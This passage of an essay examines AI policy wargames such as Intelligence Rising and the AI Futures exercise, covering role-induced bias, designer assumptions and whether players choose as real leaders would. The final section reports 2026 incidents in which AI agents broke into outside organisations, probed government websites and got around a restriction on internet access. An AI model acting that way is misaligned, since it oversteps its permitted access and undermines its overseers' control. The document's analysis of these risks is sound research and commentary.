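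Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the exercise or something similar. The instructors found it fun and engaging, and one, who taught machine learning, liked being able to raise ethics without lecturing about it. Nobody measured what students learned. The researchers also recruited the instructors largely through social media and a list of people who used the exercise, so they probably missed teachers who tried it once and gave up. Klassen and Fiesler called it "a stretch" to think that one session would deeply affect students.

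Their most useful finding is a warning from Morgan Ames, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. When she saw designers asked to imagine a user, almost all of them imagined a middle-class white person. She said people speculate from their own experience, so the exercise can reinforce stereotypes unless someone prompts them carefully. This fits what the students wrote, since none of the episodes that instructors described dealt with race, and most instructors said their classes had few students of colour. Students asked to imagine victims are therefore likely to overlook people unlike themselves.

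Changing who takes part may help more than changing the questions. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) used the Writers Room in workshops that drew on Afrofuturist design. Participants wrote about survival and resistance, and used the episodes to imagine better technology as well as criticise existing technology.

### Why play the developer?

In both exercises, players mostly consider a product from the viewpoint of the people it harms. They can see what went wrong without giving anything up to prevent it. Supporters of games such as *Intelligence Rising* argue that a future developer learns more by playing the developer, because the reasons for doing the wrong thing feel convincing only in that role.

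A student who reads that a company released an unsafe system to beat a rival will probably condemn the company. When the same student is playing a game and has a nearly finished system, a rival who may be a turn ahead and five minutes to decide, "if we do not, someone else will" sounds like common sense. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* that reached this point did not delay over safety, though many of their members had argued for caution in real life. On this view, players learn how convincing the excuse feels when they use it themselves, and may recognise it later in a meeting.

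It would be useful to recognise the excuse that a rival will release an unsafe system anyway, because it is sometimes partly right. If a rival would release an identical system on the same day, and only one system could do any damage, holding back would protect nobody. But the excuse depends on a forecast of what the rival will do, and the person making that forecast wants a particular answer. A second unsafe system can also add to the danger, even if the rival's release is certain.

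The excuse that a rival would have hurried anyway is weakest when both sides use it. Two cautious developers who hurried only for fear of each other can each truthfully make this excuse, but only because both relied on it. This is the problem of many hands with just two people. Under Thompson's test, both are clearly responsible, because both contributed and knew what they were doing. The pressure they were under may reduce their blame, but it does not shift that blame to the rival.

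The argument for playing the developer has a gap, though, because a player who feels the full force of the excuse may decide it is a good one. Someone who began the afternoon blaming developers for racing could leave believing that developers have no choice, and could later take that belief into a job at one of them. Knowing how taking a role affects a person's judgement would help show which lesson is more likely.

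### How a role changes what seems fair

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on this. Participants worked in pairs on a lawsuit over a road accident, with one playing the motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other playing the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them.

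*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the procedure. Before negotiating, each participant wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed what a real judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a dollar. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth a real dollar, so participants had reasons both to guess accurately and to settle.

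The experimenters varied only the point at which people learned their role. Half the pairs learned it before they read the testimony. The others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and written down their judgements.

Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists' guesses at the judge's award were on average $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their roles late, the gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Although the participants had no real stake in the accident, knowing which side they would take was enough to change how they read the evidence, and they then believed a neutral judge would agree with them.

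Other studies found the same tendency. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 American law students the role of counsel for one side or the other. They report that earlier research had found the tendency in practising lawyers too, so professional training does not seem to remove it.

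The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication a success, partly because the participants' biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate. It is reasonable to conclude that a role biases people's judgement, but not to expect an effect as large as the 1995 one in every game.

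This finding both supports and weakens the case for AI games. It supports the claim that playing a developer gives people something that reading cannot, since people who had a side saw the same pages differently. But what they gained was a bias they did not notice. A player on a company's team may come to believe that its safety work is adequate, or that regulation would be unfair, for the same reason that the motorcyclists expected a large award. Unless something corrects that belief, the player learns to think like a developer but learns nothing about responsibility.

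### What a role permits

The participants in the lawsuit thought they were being fair, but some players know they are behaving badly and do it anyway because a role gives them permission. Designers of live role-playing games call this permission an alibi, meaning that the character did it, so nobody should hold it against the player. The same permission lets a shy engineer write a harsh review in *Judgment Call*. In *Intelligence Rising*, it may let a considerate person lie to an ally or release a dangerous system.

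It is hard to tell from the play alone whether the player would refuse to do this in real life. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, partly in response to what the organisers seemed to want. In 2019, the researcher Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had told the guards how to behave. People had long taken the experiment as proof that a role can make almost anyone cruel. Teams that break a treaty when the facilitator offers them the chance may also be responding to what the facilitator seems to want.

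A role can also lead people to treat others badly without an alibi or a push towards cruelty. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, in which participants played detectives investigating the theft of $100. They had to get a confession and judge correctly whether the suspect was guilty. Some suspects had carried out a staged theft, while others had only knocked on a door. The detectives later reported putting more pressure on the innocent suspects than on the guilty ones. A detective who wants a confession can easily mistake an honest denial for a stubborn one, and so think that pressing harder is doing the job well.

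A player who lied because "it's only a game" may have learned nothing about real decisions, but one who acted like the detectives has a lot to learn, because the same goals and uncertainty could lead to the same conduct at work.

### Turning conduct into a question

A facilitator can separate them in the debrief. It has to include the hidden facts, because the detectives have no reason to reconsider their mistake until someone reveals that the suspect was innocent. One instructor told Klassen and Fiesler that he wished he had debriefed more after the Writers Room, because so many of the students' scenarios were close to technology that already existed.

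Simply telling players that their role has biased them is unlikely to work. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that participants who heard about the bias expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Their judgements were no less biased, and they settled no more often. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked better. One of the 23 pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs without lists. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 with the lists and $21,783 without them.

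This was a small experiment with business students, and predicting a judge's award is a different task from deciding whether to release an AI system. Still, it suggests that a facilitator should have players argue against their own decision instead of explaining why it was wrong. The list also came before the negotiation, so the best time to ask a company's team for the case against deployment may be just before the final roll, when the team can still change its decision.

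If a player says afterwards that it was only a game, the facilitator can ask what would have been different in real life. A player who answers "real people would have died" has identified a duty to those people and can try to say what it would have required. If the answer is "somebody would have stopped me", the player is relying on other people to intervene, and the facilitator can ask who they are.

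In one exercise, four teams each privately write down what share of the blame they think they deserve for a disaster. Suppose the answers are 10%, 20%, 15% and 15%. They add up to 60%, so no team accepts the remaining 40%, even though all four agree that together they caused the disaster. The teams then have to argue about who should take the rest and whether blame has to add up to 100%. If two teams could each have prevented the disaster, both can be fully responsible under Thompson's approach.

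Players will usually not discuss what they owed to the AI itself. Nobody plays the AI in *Intelligence Rising*, so nobody can complain in its role about how the companies treated it. In the AI Futures exercise, someone plays the AI, and the facilitator can ask that person which of the others' decisions seemed unfair. The answer is only a human's idea of what an AI might want. But the other players have to reply to the person playing an AI they have spent the afternoon testing, copying or threatening to shut down, and may have to decide for the first time whether they owed it anything.

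In the 1995 experiment, participants who judged the case before they learned their role stayed closer to a neutral view. A facilitator could therefore also ask everyone, before assigning teams, to write down what would make them delay the release of a powerful system. After the game, players would reread their notes, and anyone who deployed a system that failed their own test would explain what changed after they wrote it down.

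## The case that a game returns what its designers put in

Sceptics suspect that players mostly learn what a game's designers already believed. A designer chooses the prize, the deadline and the odds of disaster, and a facilitator decides what each move causes. These choices create the pressure players feel, so asking them why they released a dangerous system is worthwhile only if that pressure resembles pressure in the real world.

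### Levine's objection

Robert Levine made this case at RAND in 1964, in the exchange with Schelling and Jones later published as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), a RAND memorandum on three crisis games, lists him among the participants in its acknowledgements.

Levine complained that a crisis game combines "ersatz history", an invented future, with "ersatz people", players who lack the characteristics of the leaders they imitate. He thought the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. He also worried that playing out one future makes it seem more likely than the futures nobody played. Someone who has spent four hours in a race between America and China may leave thinking that such a race is probable, when the session has only shown that people can imagine one. Levine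 warned that readers will probably take a game's result as a policy conclusion if a report words it like one.

The result of a game cannot show that its rules are right, because the rules help to produce the result. Suppose a designer believes that no treaty on AI would last, and therefore makes cheating easy to hide. The teams cheat in a dozen sessions, which fits the designer's belief, but they might have cheated even if the belief were false. Bloomfield, who ran political games for years, conceded in 1984 that the "controlling prediction" comes before play, when the designer chooses the situation.

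Jones replied that a designer can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to last for years, and they did. His advice is harder to follow in games about AI, because people disagree about what tomorrow's equipment will be.

Schelling compared the designer to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist can't stop seeing the face, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. In the same way, designers who know every trap in a game can learn from the players how obvious the traps are. This is a good answer to the charge that designers learn nothing from their own games, but the players' reactions don't help them find out whether the real world contains the same traps.

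Forty years later, Rubel (2006), the head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, took a position between the two sides. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, he argued that games can produce valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". He thought users and analysts could learn principles for telling them apart, but that gaming would have to become a profession before its results reliably deserved the confidence people already had in them. Garbage can also come from sources other than design. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies*, which came out of discussions between a naval research organisation and Rubel's department, also covers a game's analysis, its audience and the culture around it.

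RAND's early history suggests how much a game's results can depend on who builds it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each made Cold War games in the 1950s to study how nuclear weapons would affect war and politics. Players were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' games but held back in the social scientists' games. More than the rules may have differed, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. But an official who had seen only one division's games could have badly misjudged what RAND's games had found overall.

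### Where assumptions enter *Intelligence Rising*

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* have been unusually open about this problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and that they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also say that one of the game's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. That purpose is legitimate, but it makes the game a poor way to measure how serious those risks are.

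The clearest case of circular reasoning concerns governments. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They then report noticing that companies outpace governments in most games, and include this among five insights that policymakers need to hear. The claim may well be true, and the designers also give two historical examples of it. Regulators took about a century to bring road deaths under control, and they left social media alone for over a decade. These examples are better evidence than the games because nobody set them up to produce that result.

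Assumptions enter at several other points:

- *The pace of progress.* The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be quicker than they expected, and a short period also kept the political world familiar. But a faster pace leaves governments fewer turns in which to pass a law or negotiate inspections, so it makes them look slower.
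- *The conditions for winning.* Teams often build up their military, cyber or soft power, and the facilitators explain that a lead in any of these can win the game. They also observed players competing for AI researchers, which is what one would expect when the rules make researchers the source of progress.
- *The dice.* Even if every team keeps a treaty, the facilitator typically still rolls to decide whether the technology is safe. The facilitators call it unacceptable that humanity's survival should come down to dice, but they wrote that rule. The dice represent real uncertainty, though the odds are a facilitator's judgement. If three teams deploy, raising each system's rating from 70% to 95% safe lifts everyone's chance of survival from 34% to 86%, even if the players do nothing differently.
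- *Adjudication.* Avin and colleagues said that results in the early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". Facilitators still have much to decide under the newer rules. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. The study then reports that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West.
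- *Recruitment.* Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. They played 21 of the 43 games in Britain and none in China. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, where many people already worry about AI risk. These games were large, with 20 to 60 players each, so they could account for anywhere from about a fifth to half of everyone who played.

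Facilitators can also affect the story without ruling on anyone's move. Several teams sometimes finish a powerful system on the last turn because the facilitator has announced a breakthrough as an independent discovery. In a 1973 RAND paper on designing scenarios, Peter deLeon described how a control team may have to change the situation to give a "reticent or cautious" team a reason to act. Such changes keep a session interesting, but they also make it hard to observe a possible future in which everyone is careful and not much happens.

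The complaint about recruitment is also old. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, argued that Schelling's experimental subjects were so culturally alike that he had built his conclusion into the experiments. Players who all expect a race may likewise start one because they expect it. But this bias can't easily explain why no team delayed an unsafe system, since people who worry about AI risk should be more willing than most to wait.

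The designers did not intend to persuade players that the game's pace of technological progress was accurate, and later found, to their "chagrin", that it was "surprisingly more accurate" than they had thought. A sceptic who dismissed the game in 2020 because its timeline was too fast would have been wrong. But the timeline was the designers' guess, made before anyone played. Its success shows that they were good at forecasting technology, but not that they were right about how governments behave or how often treaties fail. People who are impressed by the timeline may be too ready to believe those assumptions as well.

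A game's dependence on its designers matters especially when the game is used to teach. The designers had adopted Parson's conditions for using role-play, but Parson doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essence of a complicated problem. To teach it, in Parson's view, a designer would have to understand it correctly and know something important that the decision-makers did not.

### Changing one number in the two-developer example

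The effect of any one assumption is hard to measure in a game with four teams and free-form moves, but it takes only a little arithmetic in the invented example with two developers. Suppose both players know that each loses L points in a disaster, and that only L changes while the prize, the penalty for losing the race and the chances of disaster stay the same.

If the rival waits, waiting gives an average of 45.125 − 0.0975L and hurrying gives 70 − 0.3L. Waiting is better when

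0.2025L > 24.875, or L > about 123.

If the rival hurries, waiting gives −35 − 0.3L and hurrying gives 24.5 − 0.51L. Waiting is better when

0.21L > 59.5, or L > about 283.

Whatever the rival does, a player should hurry below 123 and wait above 283. Between these limits, the player should do what the rival does, so the best choice depends on how likely the player thinks the rival is to hurry.

| Points each player loses in a disaster | Best choice | Wait only if the chance that the rival hurries is below |
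|---|---|---|
| 100 | Always hurry | Never wait |
| 150 | Match the rival | 16% |
| 200 | Match the rival | 47% |
| 250 | Match the rival | 79% |
| 300 | Always wait | Any chance |

A designer who sets L at 100 can expect two sensible players to race, with a 51% chance of disaster. If L is 300, the designer can expect both to wait, and the chance falls to just under 10%. The designer might conclude from the first game that the pressure to race is irresistible, or from the second that developers have good sense. Either way, the designer would not have learned much from the players, because the choice of L had already determined what they should do.

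Play can be informative between the limits. At 200, two players will wait if they trust each other and hurry if they don't, and the designer can't tell from the rules which will happen. A session can then show how much players trust each other, what they say to gain trust, and whether inspections help. Before recruiting anyone, a designer should check whether the scoring leaves the players a real choice.

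The scoring in *Intelligence Rising* may give teams little reason to wait. A team does not win if a rival deploys safely or if it lives through a catastrophe. If players care only about winning, a catastrophe is no worse for them than losing the race. In the example, L would then be 50, the same as the penalty for losing, and hurrying would always be best. Most players probably also care about how the story ends, so the scoring can't fully explain why no team waited. But it is a simpler explanation than one based on how real developers behave, and the 43 games cannot rule it out.

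### Thomas Kwa's two games

Designers also have to decide what kind of people run each country. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa took part in two versions of the AI Futures exercise that differed mainly in which government was the responsible one. In the first, American leaders were much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect real ones to be. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

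In the second version, called "Optimal China", it was the Chinese leadership that was competent and worried, and it considered both an AI takeover and American control of AI unacceptable. The organisers wanted the companies, Europe and the safety community to act as the organisers expected they would in reality. This time the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributed the difference to what each country could offer. In the first game, America could still win the race if the talks failed, at some risk of a takeover, so China would agree to almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose America. In the second game, China had less computing power and nothing to offer America, which was ahead and wasn't worried about a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project,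 thought China could have played more aggressively, although it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

The organisers reversed the ending by changing a character description. Someone who played only the first version might conclude that a pause is achievable, while someone who played only the second might conclude that it is hopeless. Kwa was also unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game, where persuasion could give an AI effective control of the world early on.

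But together the two games suggest that a cautious government also needs something to bargain with, which neither game could have shown alone. This is a guess from one session of each version. The AI's player also draws its goals at random, so the two groups may have faced different AIs. And the designers chose China's shortage of computing power and the nine-month deadline. With more time or more chips, a cautious China might have done much better.

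### Missing seats

Nobody in *Intelligence Rising* plays the public. The public's interests affect the global stability score and the American elections, which the facilitator decides by rolling dice, taking into account factors such as unrest over unemployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that populations are slow to adapt to AI, and that AI decided a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. Since no player represented the voters, these findings mainly reflect how the facilitators imagined them.

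In the early free-form games, players also took the roles of health ministries, weapons companies, academics, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations. Avin and colleagues called it an open question which roles will matter. The designers later settled on two states and two companies because teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had few moves and rarely affected the outcome.

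They may be right that such groups have little influence in reality. But a team with no researchers will have little to do in a game about assigning researchers. In the real world, a union can organise a strike and voters can remove a government that ignores them. A smaller state can have more influence than its size suggests. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The choice of companies caused a similar problem. The game followed giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and brought in start-ups only as sudden shocks, although the facilitators acknowledge that small start-ups led much of the innovation in reality.

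A game for animal advocates shows what can happen when designers add roles for other groups. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI Futures exercise rewritten around farming. Some played governments and AI companies, while others played meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media. The game lasted three hours, and its story began in January 2029 with China introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa.

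These players ran into problems that probably wouldn't come up in a game about states and technology companies. Advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company, and it worked briefly. Then American companies developed artificial general intelligence, the strikers became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. The American government also revoked some advocacy groups' non-profit status, largely because of lobbying by meat producers. When the risk of war or rising prices threatened the food supply, animal welfare campaigns became less effective.

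The strike is relevant beyond animal welfare because some people hope that employees will restrain AI companies from within, and these players found that this influence might disappear just when it was most needed. One session can't show that it would, but the question could hardly come up in *Intelligence Rising*, because nobody plays the employees.

Despite the extra seats, the game ended with America and China close to war, as earlier runs had. Its agreement with other AI games is weak evidence that rivalry between great powers overwhelms everything else, though that may be true. The organisers had adapted an exercise about that rivalry and started it from what they called an amateur forecast. They said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. That might be more useful to advocates, but the organisers would again be deciding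 beforehand what the game is about.

### What designers can do about it

Every designer has to make assumptions, because a game without them would have no rules. But a designer can find out which assumptions matter by changing one at a time and running the game again. RAND researchers Niblack and Kanter (1990) tried to make this possible. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* describes a game in which they could change the values of key variables and "rerun" it, with a system for recording play for later analysis. They noted that traditional political-military games didn't usually require either.

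Testing how a rule change affects players' decisions takes many sessions. Suppose 10% of teams would delay deployment under one rule and 40% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this large difference with the usual statistical test, organisers would need about 32 sessions under each rule. That is 64 sessions, or about 256 hours of play, to test one change. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran 43 sessions in almost four years. Testing every combination of five assumptions, each with two settings, would require 32 versions of the game.

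Designers therefore have to choose which assumptions to test. Simple arithmetic, like that for the two developers, can help them find the settings at which the outcome depends on the players, so that they can use real sessions to test those. They can also share the work. CIMSEC, which publishes writing on maritime security, carried a proposal for America's armed services to use a common set of rules and carefully document how the rules affected each game. According to the proposal, several games under the same rules might show how different factors relate, but organising enough large games would be difficult.

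Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for the kind of circular reasoning that troubled Levine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have partly done this by listing most of the recurring patterns beside the related rule or part of the game, and much of the sceptics' case against *Intelligence Rising* comes from that list. Players can challenge assumptions too. Avin and colleagues considered the debrief crucial for exposing the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, and the designers later added rules for computing power because a participant asked for them. But players from the same circles as the designers are likely to share many of their blind spots, so debriefs with outsiders should be more useful.

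A result deserves more trust if it survives changes that could have overturned it. Between 1962 and 1967, American officials played the Sigma games, a series about the war in Vietnam. The organisers changed the scenario, the rules and the players, but according to War on the Rocks, an American publication on security, the games kept predicting that a strategic bombing campaign would lead to a costly quagmire. The United States bombed anyway, and the prediction proved correct. It is hard to attribute this result to the designers' own views, because it survived so many changes and was unwelcome to a government considering the policy. No AI game has yet passed a comparable test.

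Designers can state the conditions their results depend on. "Developers will not delay an unsafe system" is the sort of sentence Levine feared, because readers will take it as a finding about developers. It would be more accurate to say that teams that reach the last turn will deploy if powerful AI arrives within about ten years, a few large companies and two governments make all the important decisions, and a team gains nothing by holding back. A policymaker can dispute each of these conditions and might be able to change the third, for example by paying developers to wait or punishing those that don't. Even this version is useful only if real leaders would respond to those conditions as the players did.

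## Do players choose as real leaders would?

Realistic choices by players matter more for some uses of games than for others. The 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* are evidence about incentives only if the players decided roughly as presidents and chief executives would. If they didn't, the fact that no team delayed deployment shows only how people behave in a game.

Preparing officials for a crisis requires much less realism from players, because an official can discover a gap in her plans even if the person playing her president behaves nothing like a real one. Teaching responsibility falls somewhere in between, because a player has to feel pressure like a real developer's but can learn from it without responding as a real developer would.

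Green's role-plays suggest that inexperienced players can often reach the same decision as the real parties, but the conflicts he used were about matters such as nurses' pay. The stakes in nuclear crises are closer to those in AI games, and some of the people who handled real crises also took part in games about imaginary ones.

### What officials did in nuclear games

During the Cold War, senior American political and military leaders regularly played games about international crises. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of these games to study why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He found that players held back partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, and also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

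Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that Pauly had records of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972. After a game, the players discussed their decisions at length. Archivists could release these discussions more easily than the records of a real crisis because the decisions were imaginary. Pauly searched these discussions for five kinds of reason. Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, lack of military need in nine, damage to reputation in eight, moral objections in at most three, and worry about setting a precedent in one.

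Some players thought the games were lifelike. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, had experience with games that Schelling developed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". But a game can feel realistic even if its players make different decisions than they would in a real crisis.

The decisions also seem to match, since officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons both in these games and in reality. This is stronger evidence if the games gave players good reason to use the weapons. Ludvik points out that the earliest game in the set is described only as a "Poland crisis". NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so it would not be surprising if players also stayed out of Poland. A game called DETEX is better evidence because its designers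 tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and the players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

Ludvik would also question roughly a quarter of Pauly's judgments of which reason a passage expressed. And officials did not always hold back in games. The 1983 game Proud Prophet included a nuclear exchange.

For AI games, officials' reasons matter as much as their decisions. If officials held back mainly because they feared what would happen to them next, a game has to continue long enough for players to face similar consequences. *Intelligence Rising* ends soon after a team deploys its most powerful system, so a team that gambles and succeeds never has to deal with an angry ally, a hostile legislature or a rival that no longer trusts it. Real leaders would expect all of these, so they might be more careful than players of similar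 character.

### Comparing officials with everyone else

The officials Pauly studied were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. This comparison doesn't show that experience always makes people more cautious, so designers can't assume that real leaders would behave like their players but with more restraint.

In an experiment on counterterrorism, researchers gave the same decision to American military officers and to students at a public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more willing to settle for an option that was good enough, while the students looked harder for the best one. Officials were more restrained than students about nuclear weapons, but these officers were readier to act against terrorists. Nobody has made the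 same comparison for the decision to deploy a dangerous AI system, and these two results don't show which group would be more cautious.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In such an experiment, half the participants might read that a rival state has accepted inspections and half that it has refused. The researchers then measure how much this one fact changes people's answers. Kertzer wanted to know whether it changes elites' answers more or less than ordinary people's.

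After a correction for the number of tests, elites and the public differed in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that were not really about politics or did not test a real change, and combined others that were nearly the same. They then looked separately at the cases in which the change had clearly affected somebody.

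| Comparisons included | Number | Share in which elites and the public responded differently |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 12% |
| After removals and combining | 90 | 23% |
| Only where the change affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only where the change affected the elites | 30 | 63% |

Most of the changes had no clear effect on either group, so much of the agreement that Kertzer found may mean only that both groups ignored the same facts. The figure of 63% probably overstates the difference between the groups. Many of the elite samples were small, and selecting the cases where elites clearly reacted also selects cases where chance made their reaction look bigger than it was.

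Guntermann and Lenz also compared the two groups' answers among people who had not been shown any change. The answers were similar, with a correlation of 0.87 (the maximum is 1). But a correlation can be high even if one group is always more cautious than the other. In a separate set of foreign policy surveys, Kertzer found that much of the gap between leaders and the public disappeared once he adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests that designers who cannot recruit officials should at least recruit people who resemble them demographically.

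The players of *Intelligence Rising* mostly did not choose as real leaders would. They tended to be young, well educated and well off. Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 19 of these groups as university courses, student groups or other training courses, and four as AI companies. The list includes no governments, though officials may have been among the three groups classed as "other" or joined games elsewhere.

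If inspections make student players wait, designers have a good reason to try the same change with officials, but the result does not yet show that officials would wait too.

### Why a game might still do better than a survey

Kertzer's participants answered questions alone, whereas leaders argue with colleagues and face opponents. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, think games can get closer to real decisions for this reason, and recommend them for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, summarises four advantages that they claim over surveys:

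- *Players are more immersed.* This is true of many AI games, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found players more engaged in person than online, where email distracted them.
- *Elite players resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey participants do.* A game has this advantage only if the organisers recruit such players, which most AI games have done only in part.
- *Players interact.* AI games do this well. A team has to deal with rivals who lie, bargain and change their minds.
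- *Players face the consequences of their decisions.* A team that neglects security in *Intelligence Rising* may lose its research to thieves. But the consequence of the most important decision is a dice roll and a short story.

Tecott, then at the US Naval War College, thought these advantages plausible but untested. A game can be more lifelike than a survey, but she wrote that it is "still a leap" to conclude that players would think as policymakers would under the stress of a decision that could destroy cities and kill millions.

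### Playing China, and playing a president

Even an experienced player may know little about the person she is playing. RAND's early political games used players who had lived in the countries they represented, but organizers of AI games can rarely find such players.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that their players, who came mostly from Europe and the United States, were much more comfortable playing Western roles than playing the Chinese government or a Chinese company. The researchers were not sure that comfort made a portrayal more accurate. Players have grown more confident in all the roles over the years, which could mean they know more about AI, or only that they have heard more opinions about it.

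The players representing China usually behaved well in these games. They acted fairly consistently, took safety at least as seriously as the players representing the American government, and often assigned researchers to work on it. They may have guessed correctly how a state with no elections to distract it would act. But Western players know much more about quarrels among American politicians than about disagreements in Beijing, so they may find it easier to play China as united and sensible. None of the 43 games took place in China, where players might have objected to this portrayal.

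The facilitators could not easily correct such mistakes. They report that races ended in last-minute negotiations more often when players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders realistically. But they judged the realism themselves, and their doctorates are in computer science, information systems and the philosophy of science.

American roles were also hard to play. If the other party wins an election, the players on the American team have to switch to playing that party on the next turn, and even Americans were not good at this. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because the new government abandoned agreements that other states had relied on. They interpret the wide variation in how people played Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty. It could equally reflect what the players, few of whom may have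 been Republicans, thought of the party.

One way to avoid these problems is to leave out real countries. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game about three imaginary nuclear-armed states, Orange, Green and Purple. Players respond to the game's military problem without guessing what China would do. In the online version they are also largely anonymous, so nobody expects them to behave like a typical member of their organisation. The results cannot show what China in particular would do, but *Intelligence Rising* may not have shown that either.

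### What players do not have to lose

A chief executive who releases an unsafe system may face lawsuits, resignations and an angry board. One who holds it back may also anger the board, and may lose investors to a rival. A president has to consider legal limits, a party and a legacy. Players face none of these pressures, whatever they decide.

Because players have nothing real at stake, their choices are a less reliable guide to what real leaders would do. This doesn't show whether real leaders would be more or less careful. Some of the pressures missing from a game, such as the fear of prosecution, favour caution, but others favour haste. A player can give up an imaginary fortune to protect humanity and lose nothing, while a real executive would have to explain the decision to investors.

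Officials who play alongside colleagues and superiors may be a partial exception. They could damage their real reputations by seeming reckless, which might help explain why Pauly's players were so cautious.

Real leaders also have more help and more time. They can ask for another test, consult a lawyer or take another day to decide. In *Intelligence Rising*, a team near the end of the game has a few minutes and the facilitator's estimate of safety. A player who deploys under these conditions might well have waited if given a month to think and a report that the system had failed.

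### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, real developers made several decisions loosely comparable to the players'. The earliest, which fits the games well, came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Like the cautious player in the example with two developers, Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals.

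In the summer, companies began to pause anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

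OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access on the 20th and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.
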